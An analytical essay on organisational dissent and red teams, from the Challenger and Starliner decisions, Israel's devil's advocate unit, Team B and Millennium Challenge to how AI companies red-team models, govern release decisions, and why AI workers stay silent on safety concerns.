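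Something similar happened before Columbia's last flight. In October 2002, foam from another shuttle's tank struck a booster. For the first time, managers classed this kind of foam loss as an "action", a task to complete later, instead of the more serious "in-flight anomaly", and they set the deadline for after the next launch. The Columbia board adopted much of Vaughan's explanation. According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents.

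If Vaughan is right, encouraging people to share their doubts isn't enough, because they may have too few doubts to share. The group also needs people who had no part in the earlier decisions, and rules that require it to compare each fault with the original design. Even open-minded people can miss a danger when they look at the wrong data. People on the Challenger call argued partly about two flights with O-ring damage, one cold and one at 75°F, and the damage on the warm flight seemed to show that temperature didn't matter.

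The Rogers Commission later included the flights without damage in its analysis. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or colder had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or warmer. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is C(7,4)/C(24,4) = 35/10,626, or about 0.3%. An analyst with those 24 results could have calculated this for Boisjoly, who lacked such numbers.

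The night before the launch, several engineers saw the danger clearly and said so, which normalisation doesn't fully explain. But it helps explain why they had to prove their case. After 24 flights, their managers regarded launching as normal and thought that a delay needed justifying.

### NASA's dissent procedure

The Columbia board recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on exceptions to them. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes how the agency first gave special warrants to individual engineers, partly on the model of the US Navy's submarine safety programme. NASA later replaced the warrants with separate lines of authority for engineering and safety, and it now has another for health. These technical authorities get their funding and instructions from outside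 the projects they oversee. When a project manager wants to accept a safety risk, the authorities must formally agree that it is acceptable.

NASA also created a procedure for disagreement, which it called Dissenting Opinion until 2020 and now calls Formal Dissent. Under a policy issued by NASA (2023), someone who disagrees with a decision can either accept and fully support it or ask for a Formal Dissent. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their reasons and their recommendations, and present them together to the next level of management. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied can appeal as far as the NASA Administrator, the head of the agency. Anyone who overrules the dissent must explain why to the dissenter and to more senior managers, and the policy forbids retaliation.

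NASA's current dissent process would have given Boisjoly a recognised way to take his objection past Marshall on the night before the Challenger launch, but it might not have got the objection accepted. A dissent needs a "clear and sound rationale", and Hyde and colleagues told engineers that the process is "data-driven". Boisjoly had evidence, but his colleagues wanted numbers he couldn't give them. Managers who interpret this standard strictly might reject a warning because it is uncertain, even when the uncertainty is the reason for the warning.

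Official descriptions of a procedure are also weak evidence that people use it. When NASA briefed the Columbia board on its safety culture, its account "did not reflect reality", according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003). Hyde and colleagues, who are more candid than most, list several ways disagreements drag on. They say the most common is that managers accept a risk while people who still strongly disagree never file a Formal Dissent.

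An early test came in June 2006, before the shuttle Discovery's second flight since the Columbia accident. Harwood (2006), in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, reports that NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both voted against launching. Foam on the fuel tank's ice-frost ramps might come loose, and engineers had classed the risk as "probable/catastrophic", meaning a disaster was likely over about 100 flights. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their arguments in person and decided to launch.

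Both men wrote their "no-go" on the official certificate and added that they wouldn't oppose the flight. They thought the foam threatened the shuttle more than the crew, who could shelter on the space station until a rescue. Griffin also wanted to finish the station before the shuttle retired in 2010. Discovery returned safely, but one safe flight isn't enough to show that he was right, because the risk was spread over many flights.

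Unlike in 1986, the person deciding knew who disagreed and why, and explained his decision. But the objectors were two of the most senior people at NASA, so the episode is weaker evidence that an engineer several levels down could have done the same.

### Starliner

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station on a test flight that should have lasted 8 to 14 days. Five of its thrusters failed on the way. NASA and Boeing spent the summer arguing about whether the astronauts could safely return in it, and NASA sent it back empty. The astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. In February 2026, NASA published an investigation based partly on 66 interviews.

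The investigators found many of the problems the reforms were meant to prevent. They concluded that managers at Boeing and NASA's commercial crew programme seemed to have made up their minds before hearing everyone, which produced "organizational silence". *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes passages in which one person recalled colleagues asking "Why bother?" because a manager was already "driving in one direction". The technical authorities felt that programme managers undervalued or ignored their advice.

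Others thought they had to prove that the capsule was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had in 1986. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes interviewees who remembered yelling in meetings. Because there was no published agenda, people attended every meeting in case it decided how the crew would return. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* reports that investigators also found that overlapping roles had made it unclear who had the authority to decide.

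NASA was also under pressure to keep the programme going, and acknowledged that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. In the five years before the flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026) reports that NASA's new Administrator, Jared Isaacman, blamed more than 30 launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue".

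But the dissenters did affect the outcome. Senior officials intervened so that engineers could analyse more data before deciding how the crew would return, and NASA then chose the more cautious option. On the way down, another thruster failed, and the loss of one remaining backup would have killed anyone on board. NASA had been less careful before the launch, when it accepted the risk of thruster trouble even though thrusters had failed on both uncrewed test flights.

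The interviews record what people remembered and felt, and those who lost an argument may overstate how badly they were treated. Even so, "Why bother?" points to a gap in NASA's policy. A ban on retaliation addresses fear, but many people stay silent because they expect to be ignored.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

NASA's procedure starts only when someone objects, but intelligence agencies have tried giving a permanent group the job of objecting, which makes the group a decision red team. According to Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas*, Israeli military intelligence set up its unit in 1974, after an inquiry into why it had failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack that began the Yom Kippur War. The unit's members check and contradict the assessments of other intelligence branches. Its nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite turned out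 to be true".

On 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages. Most Israeli officials had believed that Hamas didn't want a major war. The head of the Israeli army's devil's advocate unit had warned four times in the three weeks before the attack that Hamas might soon start a confrontation, according to a Channel 12 report cited in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two of the warnings were letters to all the senior decision-makers in the army and government.

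If the report is right, the unit noticed something important and had direct access to senior decision-makers, but failed to change the prevailing view. However, a warning of a confrontation is less specific than a prediction of a mass invasion, and the account comes from a television report rather than an official inquiry. In *7 October*, Bar (2024) writes that the unit had been losing officers and that its commanders held a lower rank than before. In his view, it had lost its relevance by October 2023.

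The unit's job may also have made its warnings easier to dismiss. Suppose the chance of an attack in any month is 1%, and a critic warns in 90% of the months when one is coming. If she also warns in 60% of quiet months, a warning raises the probability of an attack only to 0.009/(0.009 + 0.594), or 1.5%. If she warns in just 5% of quiet months, the probability rises to 15%. A critic who has to contradict every assessment can therefore be right about the danger and still give her superiors little reason to believe her. How much attention the four warnings deserved depends on how often the unit had warned of attacks that never came.

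Sincere dissenters did no better. Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in Israel's electronic intelligence unit emailed senior officers to warn that Hamas's plan was no longer just on paper, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation. A lieutenant colonel replied to her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." Lawfare reports that soldiers watching the Gaza border also said their superiors had ignored their concerns. Sincere critics are more effective than assigned ones in laboratory studies, but they may lose that advantage when the people they are trying to persuade far outrank them.

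### Team B

Israel's unit may have been right and ignored. The American exercise known as Team B shows that dissenters can also be wrong and still be heeded. In 1976 some of President Ford's outside advisers thought that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. The agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let groups of outside experts write competing assessments using the same secret information as its analysts. The best-known group, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, examined Soviet strategic aims. Its members already took a harsher view of Soviet intentions than the CIA did.

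Pipes's team argued that the CIA concentrated too much on counting weapons and assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. These criticisms were worth raising, but the team also predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number. When the team found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that one might already be in use, a kind of reasoning that makes a theory almost impossible to disprove.

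A later internal review found that the CIA's own estimates between 1974 and 1986 had repeatedly overstated how fast the Soviet Union was modernising its nuclear forces, so arguing for even larger estimates pushed the agency in the wrong direction on an important question. In 1978 a Senate committee criticised the selection of the team, which represented only one part of the range of expert opinion. Nobody had appointed a second team to argue that the CIA was overestimating the Soviet threat.

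Pipes and his colleagues believed what they argued, worked outside the CIA's hierarchy and had powerful supporters. This helped them get a hearing, but didn't make their arguments right. Conclusions from the exercise also leaked to the press, so critics of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, could use them before anyone had tested the predictions.

### Millennium Challenge

A war game should be a better test than a debate, because the opponent can act on the flaws it finds. The US military held Millennium Challenge in the summer of 2002. The exercise cost about $250 million and involved more than 13,000 people, some in the field and others in computer simulations. The American "Blue" force tried new methods against a "Red" force representing a hostile country in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red.

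Van Riper expected Blue to intercept electronic messages, so he used motorcycle couriers and light signals. When Blue demanded his surrender, he struck first with a salvo of missiles and a swarm of small boats. In the simulation, he sank 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier. The controllers restored the sunken ships and continued the exercise. They later told Red to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and not to fire on aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper gave up command when he found that others were changing his orders.

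Restarting the game was reasonable because thousands of real troops were waiting to practise later stages. Some officers also argued that quirks of the simulation had made the ships unrealistically easy to hit. But once the controllers limited what Red could do, Blue's success no longer showed that its methods worked. The military conceded in its final report that Red's freedom was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted".

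The command that ran the exercise had also helped develop the ideas under test, so it had an interest in their success. It could have ended the contest when Red won, recorded the result and started a separate exercise so the troops could still practise, without turning a failed test into a successful one.

### What a decision red team needs

In 2003 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that red teams fail when they lose their independence, work too far from decision-makers or leak their findings. Micah Zenko, who interviewed practitioners for his book *Red Team* (2015), put the boss's support first and advised against red-teaming too often. Practitioners commonly want access to top leaders, protection from retaliation, freedom from the usual chain of command, and limited tenure so that critics don't absorb their colleagues' assumptions.

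| Red team | Access to the top | Protection | Outside the chain of command | Tenure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's devil's advocate unit | Its head could write to senior leaders | Unclear | No, part of military intelligence | Permanent unit | Its reported warnings didn't change the prevailing view |
| Team B | Yes | Members had careers outside the CIA | Yes | Months | Influential, but wrong on major points |
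| Red force in Millennium Challenge | Its commander could complain to the organisers | He had already retired | No, controllers could overrule him | Weeks | Won, then lost its freedom to act |

The NASA cases provide the strongest evidence that critics benefit from access to decision-makers. The people who could have stopped the Challenger launch never heard the engineers' objection, whereas Griffin heard his safety chief's in person. But Israel's unit reportedly reached all the important decision-makers and still failed. Access is more useful when leaders have asked for the criticism and have time to change course, so critics should take part before the decision rather than comment on it afterwards.

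The value of protecting dissenters is harder to judge from these cases. Van Riper was a retired officer, so he could resign his role and criticise the exercise publicly without risking a promotion, but he couldn't restore the Red force's freedom to fight. At NASA, a written ban on retaliation didn't stop people from thinking that dissent over Starliner was pointless.

Independence from the chain of command helps most when the critic also controls something that managers need. NASA's technical authorities have their own funding, and managers need their agreement to accept a safety risk. In Van Riper's case, the organisers controlled the rules of the game, so they could take away his advantage. Team B shows that an outside team also needs balanced membership and a later check on its predictions, because otherwise the people choosing the team can pick the answer they want.

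The case for limited tenure is the weakest of the four. Israel's permanent unit lost influence over the decades, but Bar attributes this to its falling size and rank, which permanence doesn't necessarily cause. Temporary teams can attract more attention, but they usually disband before anyone knows whether they were right. A sensible compromise would be to keep the unit, rotate its members and publish its record internally, so that leaders can judge how seriously to take its warnings.

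None of these conditions requires leaders to answer their critics. NASA goes further by requiring anyone who overrules a Formal Dissent to explain why. Under a similar rule, someone senior in Israel would have had to tell the head of the devil's advocate unit in September 2023 why the warnings were wrong.

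## Red teams inside companies that build generative AI

Team B and Israel's devil's advocate unit challenged their own side's beliefs. AI companies usually use "red team" to mean a model red team, which has the narrower job of finding faults in a product.

### From commission to report

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe red teaming at Microsoft in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. The company set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products.

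The testers start an operation by choosing which harm to look for, rather than a method of attack. They ask what the system can do and where people will use it, since the same model is riskier when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write fiction. They then decide whether to imitate someone such as a scammer or an ordinary user who causes a failure by accident, which the team considers probably worse.

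When the testers find a weakness, they report it and the product's developers fix it. In one operation, the testers found that a video-processing product relied on an outdated component through which an attacker could reach internal systems. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network. Microsoft tested and fixed its Phi-3 language models over several rounds.

Some harms, such as gender bias, are harder to judge. To check an image generator for it, the testers asked for pictures of secretaries and bosses without specifying gender, generated 50 images for each request and labelled them by hand. Repetition matters because a model can respond differently to the same request. If a request produces something harmful 2% of the time, a single try will miss the problem 98% of the time. Even 50 tries will miss it 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰), so a clean result is weaker evidence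 of safety than it looks.

Microsoft's testers use software to repeat and vary their tests, but rely on people to judge responses such as medical answers or replies to someone in distress. They also look into dangers that no standard test measures yet, such as a new model's ability to persuade. They therefore have some freedom to decide what counts as a problem, which many testers elsewhere lack.

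### Testing as "the last pass"

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with it as researchers or managers. They recruited participants through networks such as LinkedIn and WeChat and asked them to suggest others. Ten worked for technology companies, two of them as outsourced testers. Five were university researchers, and two worked for both universities and government bodies. The participants' systems included shopping, school and therapy apps. Most participants were in their twenties, two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming.

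After two trial interviews, the researchers refined their questions and spoke to the other 15 people for an average of 46 minutes each. They asked about daily work, relations with other departments and the effects of seeing harmful material. Two researchers coded the transcripts, and the team sorted 266 codes into 31 categories before identifying broader themes. They describe three organisational obstacles, which they call resistance, inertia and "mediocracy".

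Resistance to red teaming comes largely from its timing. In 11 cases it began after the software had been built, and in four it began just before release. If a flaw takes six weeks to fix and testers report it one week before launch, they are in effect asking for a five-week delay. If they report it ten weeks before, there is time to fix it without delaying the launch.

One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that they should let the "blue team" of defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another tested weather-prediction software and paused the sensors linked to it. His team had also generated fake reports of disasters. Leaders at first thought the reports might be entertaining enough to promote the product, but later they were "furious" and ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders could not fix the flaw, which was in the system's design.

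Inertia means that testers find little because of how the organisation has set up the work. Testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults in that training and miss other faults. One manager told testers to use their imaginations because the engineers would already have fixed any weakness documented online, although a test could have checked this. Expert advice also has limits. Psychologists helped with a therapy chatbot, but its users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them standard psychological questionnaires.

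Ren and colleagues use "mediocracy" to mean dealing with only the worst harms, often to satisfy a regulator. At a social media company, four testers each monitored a different set of banned keywords, and their discussions didn't go beyond the lists. An expert testing a government chatbot received between four and five thousand sensitive terms. A tester at an online retailer said the company would "aim to be the second least" compliant on safety. In one exception, the developers of the therapy chatbot arranged for a counsellor to follow up when people testing it showed signs of distress.

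Red teamers also tended to have little standing. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. At one company, managers gradually gave women the job of checking AI-generated pornography, because some men had complained or left and the managers thought women were less likely to quit. Most companies offered testers no formal psychological support.

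Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming while the design is still easy to change and continuing after release. They want testers to study real users, both vulnerable people and those who might misuse the system, and to involve outsiders, who are freer to speak publicly. Lists of known risks could help testers combine and repeat strategies instead of always looking for something new. The researchers also call for clear principles on balancing ethics against business interests, and for partly automated tools that leave people to define what counts as harm. Eleven of the 15 testers they asked had high hopes for such tools but didn't rely on the existing ones.

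The sample is small, comes from one country and includes many beginners, and the managers whom testers criticised didn't give their side. It can't show how common these problems are, and nobody has tested the recommendations. But starting earlier makes sense wherever the company is, because it makes it easier to agree with a tester. Even a brave tester who speaks up a week before launch still has to persuade someone to accept the five-week delay. Early tests need repeating, though, because the system will change.

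### Working conditions and independence

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red teaming can harm the people who do it. Unlike content moderators, who look at disturbing material that others have made, red teamers help create it, for example by playing a white supremacist to see whether a model will comply. Earlier interviews and press reports describe guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. But red teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their work. Pendse and colleagues don't estimate how many red teamers are harmed, but they make a good case that employers should treat the risk as a workplace safety issue. They suggest learning from how actors, therapists and conflict photographers protect themselves.

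Many red teamers aren't full-time employees, and companies encourage or require them to keep their findings confidential. Both conditions can make it harder to pursue a finding. An intern whose contract ends next month, for example, and who can't discuss a problem with anyone outside the company, will find it hard to keep raising it.

Although outside testers don't depend on the product director for promotion, they still need the company to give them access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators get only the access ordinary users have, and some also rely on the developer for money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models without an invitation may lose their access or face legal threats. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that the terms of an assessment can favour quick, numerical tests over slower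 studies of how people use a system.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with employee-like privileges. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the evaluators' independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says evaluators should at minimum have full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and receive no payment that depends on the result. Those conditions would protect what evaluators write but wouldn't require the company to act on their findings.

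### The charge of security theatre

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argued in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that AI red teaming can come close to security theatre, a precaution that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They examined six exercises, covering Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and several models at the hacker conference DEF CON. Testers found problematic behaviour in all six, but none led to a decision not to release the model.

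The exercises had little in common. Two ran for six or seven months before release, while crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some testers with limited time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get and left harder subjects unexplored. Specific examples of harmful behaviour became public in only half the cases, and it was often difficult to tell whether the developers had done enough about the risks the testers found.

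Feffer and colleagues also argued that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because it has a conflict of interest. An external team might recommend it, but usually lacks the power to enforce that recommendation.

Their criticism is narrower than their title suggests. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but object to treating a vaguely defined exercise as an answer to every worry about safety. They also provide the best evidence against the charge that red teaming is just for show. In all six cases, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

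The absence of blocked releases is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers worked from public reports and news stories. A company that drops a model because of a red team's findings may never publish a report on it. Fixing a fault and then releasing the model may also be the right decision. But if nobody has said beforehand what result would stop a release, outsiders can't tell whether the model passed a test it could have failed.

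Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions to make this clearer. Before testing, the organisers should state which version they are testing, what dangers they are looking for and how much risk they would accept. They should record who the testers are and how much time and access they have. Afterwards, they should say who will see the report, who is responsible for the fixes and how anyone will check that the fixes work.

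The most useful of these is the acceptable level of risk, because a company that commits to one in advance can't easily lower its standards as the launch approaches. Publishing the scope would also help. Companies have good reason to withhold examples that attackers could copy, but they can still list the major dangers that nobody tested.

Reporting is still patchy. Companies usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its tests and risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that these cards often leave out details of the methods, and that companies sometimes use outside evaluators without naming them. Microsoft's red team lists how to standardise methods and findings as an open question.

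### Who can stop a release

The leading companies have published rules for handling the most severe dangers. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a red team's finding doesn't stop a release unless someone more senior decides that the remaining risk is too high.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model goes through automated tests. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and can ask for deeper work, including red teaming by experts. The group then recommends whether to release the model, but the chief executive or his designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group's involvement. He or his designee also appoints the group's members and chair. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision, and OpenAI (2025) states that the board's safety committee can delay a release until concerns are resolved.

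OpenAI keeps a record of the advisory group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to write down why it accepts any risk that remains. This rule is firm, but it applies only once somebody decides that the risk is unacceptable. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The advisory group's formal role didn't depend on that team, but the change may have left fewer people whose main job was to look for such risks.

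Anthropic reviews its models in a single report every three to six months, with separate analyses for some new ones. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board may therefore see the objections only after the decision has been made.

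Anthropic requires explicit approval from both the board and the trust when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. An extra check is useful here because a company under competitive pressure can use that argument to justify almost any release.

At Google, developers prepare a safety case, an argument that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind (2025) states that general release requires a corporate governance body to approve the case. Google (2026) says the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, approves model releases. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), calls the new governance section thin and says the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited outside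 accountability.

| Company | Who makes the decision | Who else is involved | What the company records |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designate | An advisory group recommends, and the board can reverse the decision | The group's reasoning, and why the company accepts the remaining risk |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and trust receive the decision, and must approve it if it relies heavily on marginal risk | The risk report, the internal criticism and the decision |
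| Google | The Launch Review forum | A council of senior managers and Alphabet directors complements the launch forums | The safety case |

Google's approval body formally has more power than OpenAI's advisory group because it can block a release. How much this matters depends on who its members are and whether they also want the launch. OpenAI and Anthropic keep records that would let a director later find out that somebody had objected. Neither has adopted NASA's rule that whoever overrules a formal dissent must explain why to the dissenter. Without that explanation, a tester can't point out a mistake in the reasoning.

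### Contradicting the product but not the plan

Even a thorough model red team does not examine the decision to build the product. Suppose testers find that a companion chatbot for teenagers gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000, and engineers reduce this to one in 10,000. At a million conversations a day, the number of dangerous ones falls from 1,000 to 100. Somebody else still has to decide whether 100 a day is acceptable and whether the company should sell teenagers a companion at all.

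A good red team may even make those questions harder to raise, because each fault that engineers fix can strengthen the case for launching. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the practice began as an exercise in critical thinking about whether a proposed solution was suitable, but that AI companies have focused narrowly on technical weaknesses in models. A keyword list is an extreme example, since a tester can complete it without considering what the product is for.

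One exception is OpenAI's framework, which requires the company to stop developing a model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Evidence from a red team could therefore halt the plan as well as the product. But the rule covers only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and the company defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Harm from the companion chatbot would fall far short of that. The weather-software case is another exception, because a technical finding called the design into question and the leaders stopped the test.

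Most red teams may work better if they stay narrow. Developers who expect a report to cancel their project have a reason to tell testers less, and testers with no stake in the launch decision are more credible when they report a fault. But someone else must then challenge the plan. A separate decision red team could do this if it sees the testers' full findings, including the faults nobody fixed, and reports to the board before the company announces a release date.

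## Why AI workers speak up or stay silent

A company without a decision red team depends on its ordinary staff to challenge its plans. They know the product well, but they could lose their jobs for speaking up. Surveys and interviews with AI and software workers suggest how often they hold back, and why.

### The 82% survey

In *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, Mousicos (2026) reported a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry, and 40% feared losing equity, the company shares that staff typically earn over several years.

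The 82% covers concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, although the headline is about safety. An engineer who thought a sales presentation exaggerated a chatbot's accuracy counts the same as one who thought a model could help someone make a weapon.

The figure also counts anyone who has kept quiet at least once. Suppose a worker speaks up about nine concerns in ten. After 17 concerns, there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁷) that she has kept quiet at least once and a 52% chance that she has done so more than once. These numbers are close to Movchan's, even though she usually speaks up. A worker who has had three concerns and kept quiet about all of them would give the same answers.

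People who have kept quiet at work may also be more likely to answer a survey about it. If half of all AI workers had kept quiet at some point, and they were four and a half times as likely as the rest to take part, 82% of respondents would report having kept quiet. A bigger sample recruited in the same way would have the same bias. The term "AI worker" is also broad, and can mean a researcher at a frontier AI company or someone adding a chatbot to a shopping site.

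The survey is reasonable evidence that some people who build AI keep quiet at work and worry about money and future jobs. It can't show how common silence is at OpenAI or Anthropic, or whether it is increasing.

Survey results on speaking up vary widely with the question asked. Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, found that three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour because they feared retaliation, according to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*. Those employees used AI rather than built it, and Writer asked how they felt, not whether they had ever held back a concern.

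Many developers come to see problems in their own work. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a paper by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, based on a 2024 survey of 421 developers. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. But regret can come after a release, so this doesn't show that they noticed the problems in time to object.

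### Concerns without power

Interview studies are more informative about what happens after someone has a concern. The older ones largely describe companies before the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they are better evidence about that period than about today's frontier AI companies.

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI. They found that companies mostly reacted to outside pressure, accountability for ethical problems was often unclear, and incentives favoured other work.

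Widder, Zhen and colleagues found in *It's about power* (2023) that even relatively powerful software engineers often couldn't resolve their ethical concerns. They surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21, across five continents, and let participants name their own concerns instead of asking about a principle such as fairness. The researchers concluded that helping engineers identify problems isn't enough unless engineers also have the power, especially collective power, to act on them.

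For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Raising concerns was the ethics workers' job, but they had no authority to require changes, so they depended on persuasion. Product teams were usually friendly and said they wanted to help, but product managers controlled the time and money that any change would need.

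One interviewee, Sam, recalled product teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Morgan, a former engineer, said that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Siva, a director, said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because the company was well managed and such issues rarely came up. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

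Some ethics workers adapted by changing how they talked. One of them, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. This tactic makes sense when the ethical choice also improves the product, but it is less useful when the right choice is to leave the AI out, as several interviewees said it had been for one problem.

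The burden of proof was another obstacle. James, an intern at a company that made money from users' attention, worked on whether to add friction that would make its AI products more responsible. To win the argument, his team had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by slowing things down. He never saw strong enough evidence. Thiokol's engineers had faced a similar demand for proof before the Challenger launch.

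Ethics workers also lost allies when companies reorganised. James had three bosses in three months. Someone who relies on personal relationships has to start again after each reorganisation, whereas a written right to review a product would survive it.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four participants refused to be recorded. The study may therefore have missed the people with the most reason to keep quiet, although people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. The 25 interviews can show how objections fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

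### Being a "team player"

The pressure to agree is often mild. One woman had heard that she was "too negative at work", and a close confidant had told her that she complained a lot. She was now "trying to be a 'team player'" by saving her disagreements for when she felt most strongly. She mentioned no threat, but she might have given the same answer as a frightened worker in Movchan's survey.

*Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) describes her case. Companies are reluctant to let researchers watch sensitive meetings, so the researchers asked 16 people, in three company teams and one group of activists, to play a card game. Each round paired a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a complication, such as a blind user, and the players discussed what could go wrong. The researchers then interviewed 15 of the players individually about how the game differed from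 discussions at work.

People could be discouraged from speaking up by colleagues' enthusiasm as well as by their criticism. One participant said it was hard to question a new technology at a large company meeting while colleagues filled the chat with praise and thumbs-up symbols. Someone else worried that voicing criticism could affect who they could work with later.

Teams also set concerns aside as "out of scope" without having to call them wrong. When someone raised the climate impact of large language models in a big team meeting, the reaction was that the company had told the team to use the models, so it was using them. Discussions tended to move quickly to technical fixes. Staff, like model red teams, could question how to build a product more easily than whether to build it.

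Other people doubted themselves. A woman without an engineering background described her reaction when an engineer seemed to be mistaken: "he's an engineer, and he's been here 20 years, maybe I'm wrong." She may sometimes have been right to defer to him, but if everyone with a different background defers, the team loses the independent judgement that makes an outsider useful.

Several participants found it easier to talk because their manager wasn't there. One said of the game, "it's not going to impact my paycheck next month." But the members of one team who played with their manager said they didn't censor themselves, so a manager's presence doesn't always silence people. That team had only three members, though, so the manager could probably have guessed who said what.

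These pressures have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Pressure | Support in the surveys and interviews | What might relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Strong: interviewees describe it, and it was a leading fear in Movchan's survey | Colleagues who share the doubt and say so |
| Promotion | Strong: Ali and colleagues found that careers depended on launches and product metrics | Performance reviews by someone with no stake in the launch |
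| Equity | Some: mainly Movchan's survey | Shares that the company can't withhold because of a dispute |
| Visa status | Indirect: *It’s about power* found that personal precarity limited action | Legal help and a long notice period |
| Loyalty to a mission | Weak, and it can work in either direction | Critics from outside the company |
| Belief that speaking is futile | Strong in interviews | A duty to answer objections, with reasons |

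Someone on an American H-1B work visa who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave the country. This deadline gives her a strong reason to avoid annoying her manager, but we can't infer from it how many visa holders keep quiet.

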